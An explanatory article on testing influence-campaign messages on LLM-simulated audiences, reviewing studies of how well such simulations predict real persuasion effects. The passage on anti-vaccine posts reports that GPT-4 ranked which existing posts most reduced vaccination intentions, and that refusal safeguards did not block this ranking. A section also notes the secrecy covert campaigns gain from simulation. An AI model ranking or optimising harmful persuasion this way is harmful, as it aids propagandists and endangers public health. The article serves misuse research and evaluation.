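# Rehearsing influence campaigns on simulated audiences

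## What it means to rehearse a campaign on a simulated audience

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does. Vaccination drives, election advertising and covert propaganda are all examples, and their content may be true or false. Campaigners have long pretested their messages, meaning they try them on small groups before paying to spread them. Since the early 2020s, they have also been able to use a simulated audience. They describe a few hundred people to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it answers questions as if it were each of them. The campaign can then test and rewrite its messages on this audience before any real person sees them.

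The members of a simulated audience are agents, though often simple ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes this type of agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that composes the model's instructions, calls the model and processes its answers. In a simple rehearsal, each agent reads one message and answers a question or two. In more elaborate rehearsals, agents also keep a memory, follow other agents and pass posts on to them.

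### The rehearsal loop

The procedure has the same skeleton whatever the campaign is for:

1. Staff, or a language model, write several candidate messages.
2. The software shows each candidate to the simulated people, and also records their answers when they have seen no message.
3. It reads off the responses: an answer to an attitude question, a stated intention, a decision to click or share.
4. The campaign keeps the candidates that score best and drops or rewrites the rest, often using the objections that the simulated people gave.
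5. The rewritten messages go back to step 2. When the scores stop improving, the campaign shows the survivors to real people.

*LLM services in the management of social communications* describes a small version of this loop. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes messages and alters their tone, framing and content, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the original with the altered version. Success is measured by the effect on "virtual personalities" that the model plays. Steps 1 through 4 can run without a human audience. The value of step 5 depends on transfer, the degree to which results from a simulated audience hold for real people.

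### A worked example

Suppose a city health department wants more residents to get vaccinated against flu and has drafted three messages. Message A gives the number of people hospitalised by flu last winter, B says where to get the vaccine free and without an appointment, and C calls vaccination a duty to one's neighbours. The department sets up five simulated residents (a real rehearsal would use hundreds) and asks each how likely they are to get vaccinated this autumn, from 0 to 100. All the numbers in this example are invented.

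| Simulated resident | No message | A: hospital figures | B: free clinic | C: duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, 71 | 80 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| Delivery driver, 29 | 30 | 34 | 44 | 28 |
| Nurse, 45 | 90 | 92 | 90 | 94 |
| Student, 20 | 40 | 42 | 54 | 40 |
| Farmer, 58 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 22 |
| Mean | 55 | 58 | 62 | 54 |
| Treatment effect | | +3 | +7 | −1 |

The treatment effect of a message is the difference it makes to the outcome. Here, that is the mean answer with the message minus the mean answer in the control condition, where residents saw no message. Message B has the largest effect, at 62 − 55 = +7, while message C does slightly worse than no message.

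Experiments on people need random assignment because nobody can both see and not see a message, so researchers compare two randomly assigned groups instead. A simulated person can answer under every condition, starting afresh each time. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a GPT model answers a survey about prices in the role of members of the public, defines the effect on simulated person i as τᵢ = g(1; xᵢ) − g(0; xᵢ). Here g is the model's answer, 1 and 0 stand for treated and untreated, and xᵢ is the person's demographic description. In the table, message C has an effect of 22 − 35 = −13 on the farmer and +6 on the retired teacher. A campaigner who trusted these figures would send C to people like the teacher and not to people like the farmer.

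Suppose the department then runs the experiment on several thousand actual residents and measures effects of +1, +2 and 0. The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise in a straight line). Here r is exactly 1, because the predictions (+3, +7, −1) and the measurements lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Yet the department expected seven points from message B and got two. A high correlation means that the predictions match the order and relative spacing of the effects, but not necessarily their size. In 70 real survey experiments, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found a strong correlation between simulated and measured effects, and the published version,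 *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, adds that the predictions systematically overstated effect sizes.

Sampling noise in the measured effects lowers their correlation with the predictions (r), even when the predictions are good. Researchers therefore often also report an adjusted correlation, which estimates how well the predictions would match effects measured without error. They usually calculate it by dividing r by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between messages. For example, if the raw r is 0.60 and the reliability is 0.64, the adjusted correlation is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Because the adjusted figure is normally higher than the raw one, comparing one study's adjusted correlation with another's raw correlation is misleading.

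### How well pretests on people work

A simulated audience should be judged against the human pretest, which is weaker than its wide use suggests. In the usual pretest, members of the target audience rate messages. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a typical case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In two pretests, 1,596 participants judged the persuasiveness of 56 messages, 31 based on past research and 25 taken from a pool of 600 crowdsourced ones. The researchers then tested the four top-rated messages and a standard public health message in an experiment with a control group that saw no message, and measured whether people intended to take more precautions than before.

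Going from ratings to experiment in this way assumes that the messages people call persuasive are the ones that persuade. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested this assumption using 151 comparisons between pairs of messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The better-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which is not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between ratings and effects was about −0.05.

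A 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude after correction for measurement error. Defenders of ratings could cite this result, but O'Keefe replies that the correlation compares people, whereas a pretest has to compare messages. For example, smokers might watch two anti-smoking advertisements. Those already planning to quit may praise both and later quit, while committed smokers dismiss both and keep smoking. The ratings would then predict very well who will quit without helping a campaign choose which advertisement to broadcast.

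Pretests work better when they measure a message's effects than when they collect opinions about it. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A pretest that measures intentions in randomly assigned groups is therefore a reasonable guide to which message will change behaviour.

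A model judge, a language model that scores a text for persuasiveness, uses the form of human pretest that O'Keefe found close to useless. The flu example uses the better form, because it measures intentions and compares them with a control. That is a reason to prefer the flu example's design, although the simulated intentions may still be wrong.

The differences that any pretest must detect are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average difference for a typical choice corresponded to a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that was more persuasive on average could easily be less persuasive in the next study. General rules of persuasion are therefore a poor substitute for testing the particular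 message, which helps explain the appeal of a test that costs almost nothing.

### Personas and two ways of asking

A persona is the description that tells the model whom to imitate. It can be as short as a sentence, such as one describing a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, an example from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026). It can also be long. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,290 attributes and excludes contradictory combinations, such as a person who lives alone in a household of several people. Work by Argyle and colleagues popularized the idea. As *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design* recounts, it showed that a model with personas can mimic the average survey answers of American subgroups.

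A campaign can use a model to test messages in two ways. It can have the model play many different people and average their answers, or it can describe the audience and the messages and ask the model to predict which message will do best and by how much. Role-playing produces a range of answers and a list of objections that a writer can use. A forecast takes only one call to the model and draws on whatever the model learned in training about how such messages perform.

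Adding detail about the simulated person does not reliably make predictions more accurate. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used headline tests from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded their clicks. A panel of ten demographic personas and a plain "generic reader" each gave every headline thirty scores. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winning headline in 42.0% of tests and the generic reader in 61.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed a similar gap. These results come from one fixed panel, and a better-designed one might be more accurate.

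Personas change how a simulated audience responds. Zhu and colleagues had simulated clients judge two revisions of a business contract. Acceptance of the first revision was 17.25 percentage points higher than acceptance of the second with personas, but 15.50 points lower without them. The instructions to the model also differed in other ways, and without real clients to compare against, there is no way to tell which ranking was right. Bang and colleagues compared simulated respondents with human answers from three American surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. A campaign that splits its simulated audience by party is therefore likely to overstate the differences between parties.

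### Three uses, and the accuracy each needs

The least demanding use of a simulated audience is to rank finished messages, because only the order matters and some errors cancel. If every resident in the flu example had overstated their intention by ten points in every condition, the treatment effects would be unchanged. But a model can also come close to people's individual answers and still get the effect of a message wrong, so *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) scores models separately on the two kinds of error. In *Synthetic audiences*, Khalil Cassimally, a consultant to newsrooms, recommends using simulated audiences to narrow the options but never to decide, because they can rank options but cannot give magnitudes such as willingness to pay.

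Ranking is also easy to check against records of behaviour. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. A small open model, asked which headline it would click, chose correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The much larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.1%. After further training on the clicks from earlier tests, the small model reached 86.5%. Before that training, it had favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks. So an organisation with a large archive of its own past tests may need a frontier model and personas less than a newcomer does.

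Training a writer model on the responses requires a more reliable simulated audience than ranking messages does. A language model drafts a message, the simulated audience scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the writer to make high-scoring text more likely, over thousands of rounds. The scores must hold up on messages unlike any the simulated audience has been checked on, because training pushes the writer towards whatever that audience overrates. A scoring error that would lead to one bad choice in a ranking exercise teaches the writer to keep producing the kind of message that was overrated.

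Simulating spread through a network requires another kind of accuracy, because the posts each agent chooses to share determine what other agents see next. Predicting average treatment effects is not enough. The simulation must also correctly predict who shares what with whom and how opinions change under repetition and argument, and each agent's mistakes affect what the next agent sees. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, surveys earlier research on all three: models that score arguments, persuaders trained by reinforcement learning (the trial-and-reward method just described) and simulated social environments.

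### Why rehearse this way

The first reasons to rehearse a campaign on a simulated audience are cost and speed. Zhu and colleagues, who write about product testing, observe that recruiting people with a particular illness or profession is slow, and that repeating the study after every revision adds further delay. A simulated cohort stays available, and the tester can change one attribute while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do with real people.

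They also note that a live trial exposes customers to an untested design and may damage the relationship. Testing messages carries the same risk: a health department that tries an appeal to duty on real farmers could put them off vaccination. For a covert campaign, a simulated audience also helps keep the work secret. When a campaign pretests on people, participants read the drafts, a survey firm keeps the questionnaire, and someone may talk to a journalist. A simulated audience leaves at most a record with the company that supplies the model, and not even that if the campaign runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

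Political and commercial buyers use the method, and so do researchers with public aims. Luke Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that if he were designing a study to raise trust in vaccines or shift attitudes on climate, he would first simulate it to augment his intuition, but would still get the result from human subjects. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses simulated respondents to choose among candidate survey questions. In medicine, *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* considers simulated patients as a first screen for the documents people take home from hospital. The simulation, however, was most reliable for groups whose members respond alike and least reliable for groups with varied responses, which are the groups a readability test most needs to capture.

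## Predicting real experiments, including which anti-vaccine posts do most harm

Researchers can test whether a simulated audience can stand in for a real one by having it predict the results of experiments already run on people. Much of the evidence comes from a single project by the social scientists Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer, which appeared as a working paper in August 2024 and in *Nature* in July 2026. They tested GPT-4 on ordinary survey experiments and on large studies comparing rival messages. To see whether someone could misuse this ability, they also had the model predict which Facebook posts would most discourage people from getting vaccinated against COVID-19.

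### Seventy experiments, run again on GPT-4

The project's archive contains 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original experimenters preregistered all of them, filing their plans before collecting data, which leaves less room to report only the successes.

For each experiment, the team gave GPT-4 a demographic profile of a hypothetical American, the material participants saw in one condition, and the survey question. GPT-4 estimated how that person would answer. The team repeated this for a representative range of profiles and every condition, calculated effects as in the flu example, and compared each one with the effect the original experimenters had measured.

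The archive changed between the two versions of the paper:

| | Working paper, 2024 | *Nature*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Effects in megastudies | 346 | 606 |

The *Nature* version reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The more detailed figures below come from the working paper, which used a smaller archive. In that paper, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, at least as high as the human forecasters'.

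GPT-4 overestimated the sizes of the effects, however. To correct for this, the working paper multiplies its predictions by 0.56, so that a predicted gain of 5 points becomes 2.8. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* version, similarly says the predictions were about twice as large as the measured effects.

Matching human forecasters is an achievement, though how hard it is depends on the experiment. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, compared GPT-4 with 119 human experts on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the experts' pooled forecasts at 0.87. Forecasts from GPT-3.5, the previous generation, correlated at only 0.07. In the *Nature* study,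 according to Bickley, combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so people and GPT-4 must make partly different mistakes.

The ability is widely available. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hewitt and colleagues host a public web demo that predicts the effects of experiments on American adults, using GPT-4o-mini to keep costs down.

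### Why rival messages are harder to rank

GPT-4 may be unable to rank five drafts of the same leaflet, despite a correlation of 0.85 across 70 studies. Suppose an experiment about an obscure tax rule tests three messages with true effects of 9, 10 and 11 points, and an experiment about abortion, on which people have firmer views, tests three messages with effects of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 10 and 9 for the tax messages and 3, 2 and 1 for the abortion messages ranks both sets in exactly the wrong order. Its correlation across all six messages is still 0.92, because it correctly predicts larger effects for tax than for abortion.

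A mixed archive contains many such easy comparisons, because topics differ in how settled people's opinions are and survey questions differ in how closely they match what participants have just read. A campaign has one topic and one goal, so knowing about these differences does not help it.

The campaign's situation is closer to a megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many messages or interventions on the same outcome. Within megastudies, the working paper's correlations fell to 0.47 for survey experiments and 0.27 for field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. In the larger *Nature* archive, correlations were also lower for megastudies than for the 70 experiments, but they were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters, who also find these comparisons hard.

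Noise causes part of the fall. Suppose the true effects in a megastudy have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point, and the sampling error of each measured effect is also 1 point. Real differences then make up half the variance in the measurements, and even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the sampling error stayed the same, a perfect forecaster would reach 0.98. Without sampling error, GPT-4's correlation when ranking similar messages would probably be higher than 0.47, though still well below 0.85.

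### Accuracy for subgroups

Campaigns often want to know which people a message will influence, as well as how many. A model might accurately predict a message's effect on women and its effect on men, but not which effect is larger. This can happen when the two effects are usually similar, because a good estimate of the average effect will then be close to both.

Bickley reports that GPT-4 did well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The working paper found raw correlations close to zero between the predicted and measured differences in how groups responded to a treatment.

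That result is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. If the sampling error is 2 points in each group, the difference between the groups has a sampling error of about 2.8 points. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, only a ninth of the variation in the measured differences would be real, and a perfect forecaster would score about 0.33. The experiments may simply have been too small to show whether GPT-4 can predict who responds. But they do not support targeting based on a simulation. In the flu example, the simulated farmer and teacher reacted in opposite ways to an appeal to duty, and a health department would have no good reason to act on that contrast.

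Hoq and Weninger (2026) give another reason for caution. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, they simulated each participant in a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. Several models reproduced the direction of the main effects. But the models differed from one another in the size of the effects and in how the effects varied with other factors, so at least some must have been wrong about what makes a person more or less responsive.

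### Which vaccine posts do most harm

For the misuse test, the team needed harmful messages whose effects on people had already been measured. They found them in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024). That study combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 vaccine-related links had affected the vaccination intentions of Facebook's American users.

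GPT-4 predicted how posts from this research would change people's intention to get vaccinated. Hewitt and colleagues report a raw correlation of 0.49 between the predicted and measured effects, and an adjusted correlation of 0.96. The five posts predicted to be most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points in the human data.

The adjustment of the correlation from 0.49 to 0.96 is very large. If it follows the usual formula, the reliability of the measured effects is (0.49 / 0.96)², or about 0.26, meaning that roughly a quarter of the variation in measured effects came from real differences between posts and the rest was noise. A perfect forecaster would then have reached a raw correlation of about 0.51, and GPT-4 reached 0.49. The low raw figure is not reassuring, because someone who wants to pick harmful posts cares about their true effects.

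The adjusted figure is still fragile, because it depends on an uncertain estimate of reliability. With the same raw correlation, a reliability of 0.50 would give an adjusted figure of 0.69, 0.35 would give 0.83, and 0.20 would give 1.10, which is impossible for a true correlation. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's ranking was about as good as such noisy data could reveal than that it was 96% right. The posts may also have been fairly easy to tell apart. If they included both alarming and reassuring stories about vaccines, a model could score well by separating the two, even with little idea which of the alarming stories was worst.

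The drop of 2.77 points is the more useful result because it does not depend on the adjustment. The team picked the five posts using GPT-4's predictions, so the human data provide a fair test of the choice. Picking the posts with the worst measured effects would have inflated the average, because posts that looked worse by chance would have been more likely to make the list. The drop includes whatever harm an average post in the collection would have done, so only the rest reflects GPT-4's skill in choosing.

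A post's total harm also depends on how many people see it, which GPT-4's ranking does not predict. Allen and colleagues multiplied persuasive effect by exposure and found that unflagged content encouraging vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. The flagged posts were more damaging to those who saw them, but few people did. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), one of the most viewed links was a true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after being vaccinated. Allen estimated that unflagged sceptical content may have lowered Facebook users' vaccination intentions by 2.3 percentage points. That estimate covers everything users saw over the period, whereas the 2.77 points come from showing people particular posts in an experiment, so their similarity is a coincidence.

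The safeguards did not prevent the ranking. As Bickley describes it, a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help identify which existing ones would work best. A propagandist who has true but frightening news stories does not need a model to write falsehoods. A request to rank messages also looks much like one a health agency might make to decide which rumours to answer first. In response, Hewitt and colleagues proposed second-order guardrails, which would restrict predicting harmful effects as well as writing harmful text.

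### Did the model remember the answers?

GPT-4 was trained on much of the public internet, which may include papers reporting these experiments, so the correlations could reflect memory rather than any grasp of how people respond. Hewitt and colleagues checked this with studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, higher than the overall figure, though they were different experiments and may have been easier to predict. In the *Nature* version, correlations also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the training cut-off. Memory is therefore a poor explanation for the main result.

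The vaccine test is also fairly safe on this count, because Allen and colleagues published their study in May 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

In October 2026, Vivalt published a stricter test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). She gave six models the registered plans of trials, most of them in economics, and asked for the size of each effect. The models forecast the effects directly, without role-playing participants or using the web. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all with results first made public in 2026, and each model forecast only results released after its cut-off. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

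GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, against 0.082 for forecasting each effect as the average of the other papers' effects. Its mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Most of the exaggeration seen in GPT-4 was gone. Measured effects rose by 0.86 points for each extra point that GPT-6 Astra predicted, and by 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 on the same papers.

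Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so users can get some warning of which forecasts to distrust.

To guard against leaks, Vivalt excluded any paper with findings that had surfaced earlier, including in talks or on authors' own web pages. Models also had to report any result they recalled, which they did for some of the excluded papers but none of the remaining ones. When Vivalt dropped up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, every model still beat the average of the other papers.

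These errors are small by the standards of economics but not compared with the effects of persuasion. For a yes-or-no outcome such as getting vaccinated, if half of people say yes, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points, roughly the whole effect of the five worst vaccine posts. Vivalt's figures also pool questions from many different trials, so, as with the 0.85, a model can do well on them without being able to rank competing messages.

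### Beyond American surveys

All 70 were survey experiments run in the United States, and they measured participants' stated attitudes and intentions rather than their behavior. GPT-4 may have done well because it has learned a lot about how Americans answer questionnaires.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a GPT model on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is easier than predicting an effect's size, and someone who assumed that journals rarely print null results could usually rule out the "no relationship" option.

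Over repeated attempts, the model was nearly always right about 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong about 18%. Averaging its answers would not have exposed those errors, because the model kept repeating them. It had the most trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects for influence campaigns.

Evidence from other countries is less favourable. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Zonghan Li and Feng Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku imitate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The language models missed the measured average effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, while two simple statistical models fitted to human data missed by 4.3 to 4.4. All three language models are small and were cheap even when new,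 so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

The errors were largest for pro-environmental action, partly because, according to Li and Ji, the simulated participants acted on their beliefs more consistently than people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the human participants and between 0.39 and 0.75 among the simulated ones, depending on the instructions. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, predicted attitudes generally shifted as expected, but predicted action showed no consistent pattern.

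O'Keefe's review of 317 studies found that attitudes and intentions rank messages much as behaviour does, so a simulated pretest could be enough for a campaign that wants only a ranking, even if it ignores action. In the climate data, however, interventions that did more for belief did not do more for action (the correlation was −0.03). Eleven interventions are too few to overturn O'Keefe's review, and both results could be correct, because belief in climate change is further removed from any particular act than an intention to perform it is. The vaccine test measured intentions, which are likely a better guide to behaviour than general beliefs, but it did not count vaccinations.

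### Newer models and effects that do not exist

A good simulated audience must also show when a message has no effect, and simulations have a poor record of this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulated participants, describes a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 randomly chosen studies. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A campaign that relied on such an audience would seldom find out that none of its drafts worked.

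More capable models do not necessarily fix this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares recent models with Chiron, a model adapted to simulate people. On studies it had not seen, Chiron predicted the direction of effects correctly 90.5% of the time, against 78.6% to 83.3% for the other models. The other models also overstated effects so often that they correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the null results, while Chiron identified 14. However, Chiron detected only 20 real effects, while the others detected 29 to 31.

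Three frontier models made larger errors on standardised effect sizes than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smaller open model from which the developers started, probably because the simulated people were too alike. A standardised effect is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a message moves people by 2 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standardised effect is 0.1. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 4, the same 2 points give an effect of 0.5. The developers attribute this uniformity to the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In one study, all three frontier models gave identical answers within each condition.

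This seems to conflict with Vivalt's finding that recent models estimate effect sizes well. The studies and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but how the model is asked probably matters. Vivalt asked models to forecast the effect directly, which they can do using what they have learned about similar trials. In a role-play, the effect is calculated from hundreds of separate answers, and any lack of variety among them distorts the result. A campaign may therefore get a better estimate of a message's effect by asking the model for a forecast than by simulating an audience.

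### Training on past experiments

If ordinary training makes simulated people too uniform, training on real answers might restore the variety. To try this, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. Each record gives a participant's demographic profile, the condition they were in, the question and their answer. They fine-tuned two open models on these records, continuing the training to make the real answers more probable, and named the resulting models Socrates.

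The models were fine-tuned on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. Scores measure the distance between the simulated and human distributions of answers, so lower is better. Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.205, no better than spreading answers evenly over the scale (0.203). Fine-tuning lowered its score to 0.151. GPT-4o scored 0.174, and the best achievable score, given the noise in the human data, was about 0.125. Fine-tuning also narrowed the gap between the demographic groups predicted most and least accurately, by 10.6% in the smaller Llama model.

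At the same time, accuracy for individual people fell slightly, from 72.9% to 69.5%. This can happen because a model that reproduces the real spread of opinion will sometimes assign an extreme view to a moderate. Giving everyone the average answer avoids such large errors, but it makes all the simulated people identical.

The gains were much larger when the training data included part of the same experiment. When the Llama model was trained on three-quarters of the conditions, its answers in the remaining conditions were 71% closer to the human answers than before fine-tuning. A campaign with records of its own past tests could fine-tune a model on them in a similar way.

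But the 71% probably overstates what such a campaign would gain. Most messages shift answers only a little, so a model that has learned how people usually answer a question will come close to the distribution for a new message even if it makes no use of the message. Kolluri and colleagues scored how well the distributions matched, but not the differences between conditions, which show a message's effect. Li and Ji found that a model can improve on the first measure while getting much worse on the second. When they showed their three models examples of real answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

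## Whether a model changes its mind when the person would

Tailoring campaign messages to individuals requires predicting how one person will respond to one text. These predictions are hard to check because experiments on people compare groups and so measure only average effects.

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView partly solves this problem. Its users post an opinion with their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers with a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. The forum therefore holds thousands of cases in which a particular person has said whether a particular argument changed their mind.

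### Eight models read the same arguments

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used this record to test eight language models. From 2,262 posts, they paired each reply that had earned a delta with a randomly chosen reply to the same post that had not, for a total of 3,016 pairs. They left out deltas that came only after further discussion, so that each verdict concerned a single argument. Each model played the poster, receiving the post as its own along with one reply at a time, and stated whether that reply had changed its view.

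The models' judgments differed from the posters' on 41.1% to 46.1% of the replies. Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so random guessing would have been wrong about 50% of the time.

Chen and colleagues report the result as Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures how much two sets of verdicts agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows the calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with its published error rates converted to counts per 1,000 replies.

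| | Model: view changed | Model: view not changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster: view changed | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Poster: view not changed | 376 | 124 | 500 |
| Total | 796 | 204 | 1,000 |

Model and poster agree on 420 + 124 = 544 replies, a share of 0.544. To find the share expected by chance, suppose the model had accepted 79.6% of the replies at random. It would have matched the posters' acceptances in 0.796 × 0.5 = 0.398 of cases and their refusals in 0.204 × 0.5 = 0.102, for a total of 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

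κ = (0.544 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.088

Across the eight models, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. With equal numbers of successful and failed replies, kappa equals the model's acceptance rate for successful replies minus its rate for failed ones. Gemini accepted 84.0% of the successful replies and 75.2% of the failed ones, a gap of 8.8 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of 17.8 points.

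If a campaign used GPT-5.5's verdicts to choose between the two replies in each pair, and tossed a coin when the model accepted both or neither, it would pick the successful reply 58.9% of the time. That is close to the 58% that O'Keefe found for human ratings of persuasiveness, although the materials are too different for the match to mean much. A campaign that sends millions of messages could still benefit from a nine-point advantage over chance, but it would choose wrongly for about two people in five.

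The models reached similar error rates in different ways. Gemini accepted most arguments, while GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, rejected 62% of the replies that had actually persuaded the poster. The wording of the instructions mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 20%, but its total error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%. A campaign could therefore get very different predicted conversion rates from this model by changing the point of view in the instructions, without learning more about whom it would convert.

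Running the test again does not help much either. Seven of the eight models gave largely the same verdicts in three repeated runs, so averaging the runs would leave most of their errors in place. A panel of different models would not remove these errors, since several models may endorse a draft because they share a mistake. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest of these values was higher than the kappa between any model and the posters.

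### What the models overrate

Chen and colleagues related the verdicts to measurable features of the texts to find out what the models respond to. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links to outside sources, but they differed on novelty. Chen and colleagues measured novelty as the share of distinct words in the post and reply combined that appeared in only one of the two, leaving out common words such as "the". The odds ratio for novelty was 1.15 among the posters and 0.91 among the models, which means that replies with more new material succeeded more often with people but less often with models.

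Posters were also somewhat more open to replies in confident language, which made no clear difference to the models. The models marked down replies that used "we" and "our", which made no difference to the posters. Chen and colleagues add that models favour formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated effect is almost the same for people (1.06) and models (1.05). It was statistically significant only for the models, whose analysis pooled eight times as many verdicts.

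A separate analysis sorted the replies by whether they appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, which includes personal experience as well as expertise and cited authorities. Purely emotional replies changed the posters' minds 41.7% of the time and the models' 24.3% of the time. Only about 60 replies (1.0%) were purely emotional, so the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 54%. There is more data on the models' preference for credibility. About 900 replies combined all three appeals, and they persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models on average. Since those replies also contained emotion, the models seem to discount emotional appeals that nothing else supports, rather than emotional language in general.

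Suppose the health department from the flu example writes to a farmer who has said he is too busy to get vaccinated. On this evidence, a simulated farmer would favour a letter in which a doctor sets out her credentials and goes back over the farmer's point about being busy. The simulation would underrate a neighbour's plain account of a frightening week in hospital, and also an argument the farmer had not raised himself, such as who would feed the animals if he fell ill. If the department rewrote its drafts to raise their score with the simulated farmer, each round would take them further from what persuades the real one.

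These preferences come from one forum, where people ask strangers to argue with them and mostly receive long, reasoned replies. Election adverts and short videos reach people who have not asked for an argument, and emotion may matter more in persuading them. Within the forum, agreement between models and posters was about equally poor for claims of fact, value and policy.

### Noise in the verdicts

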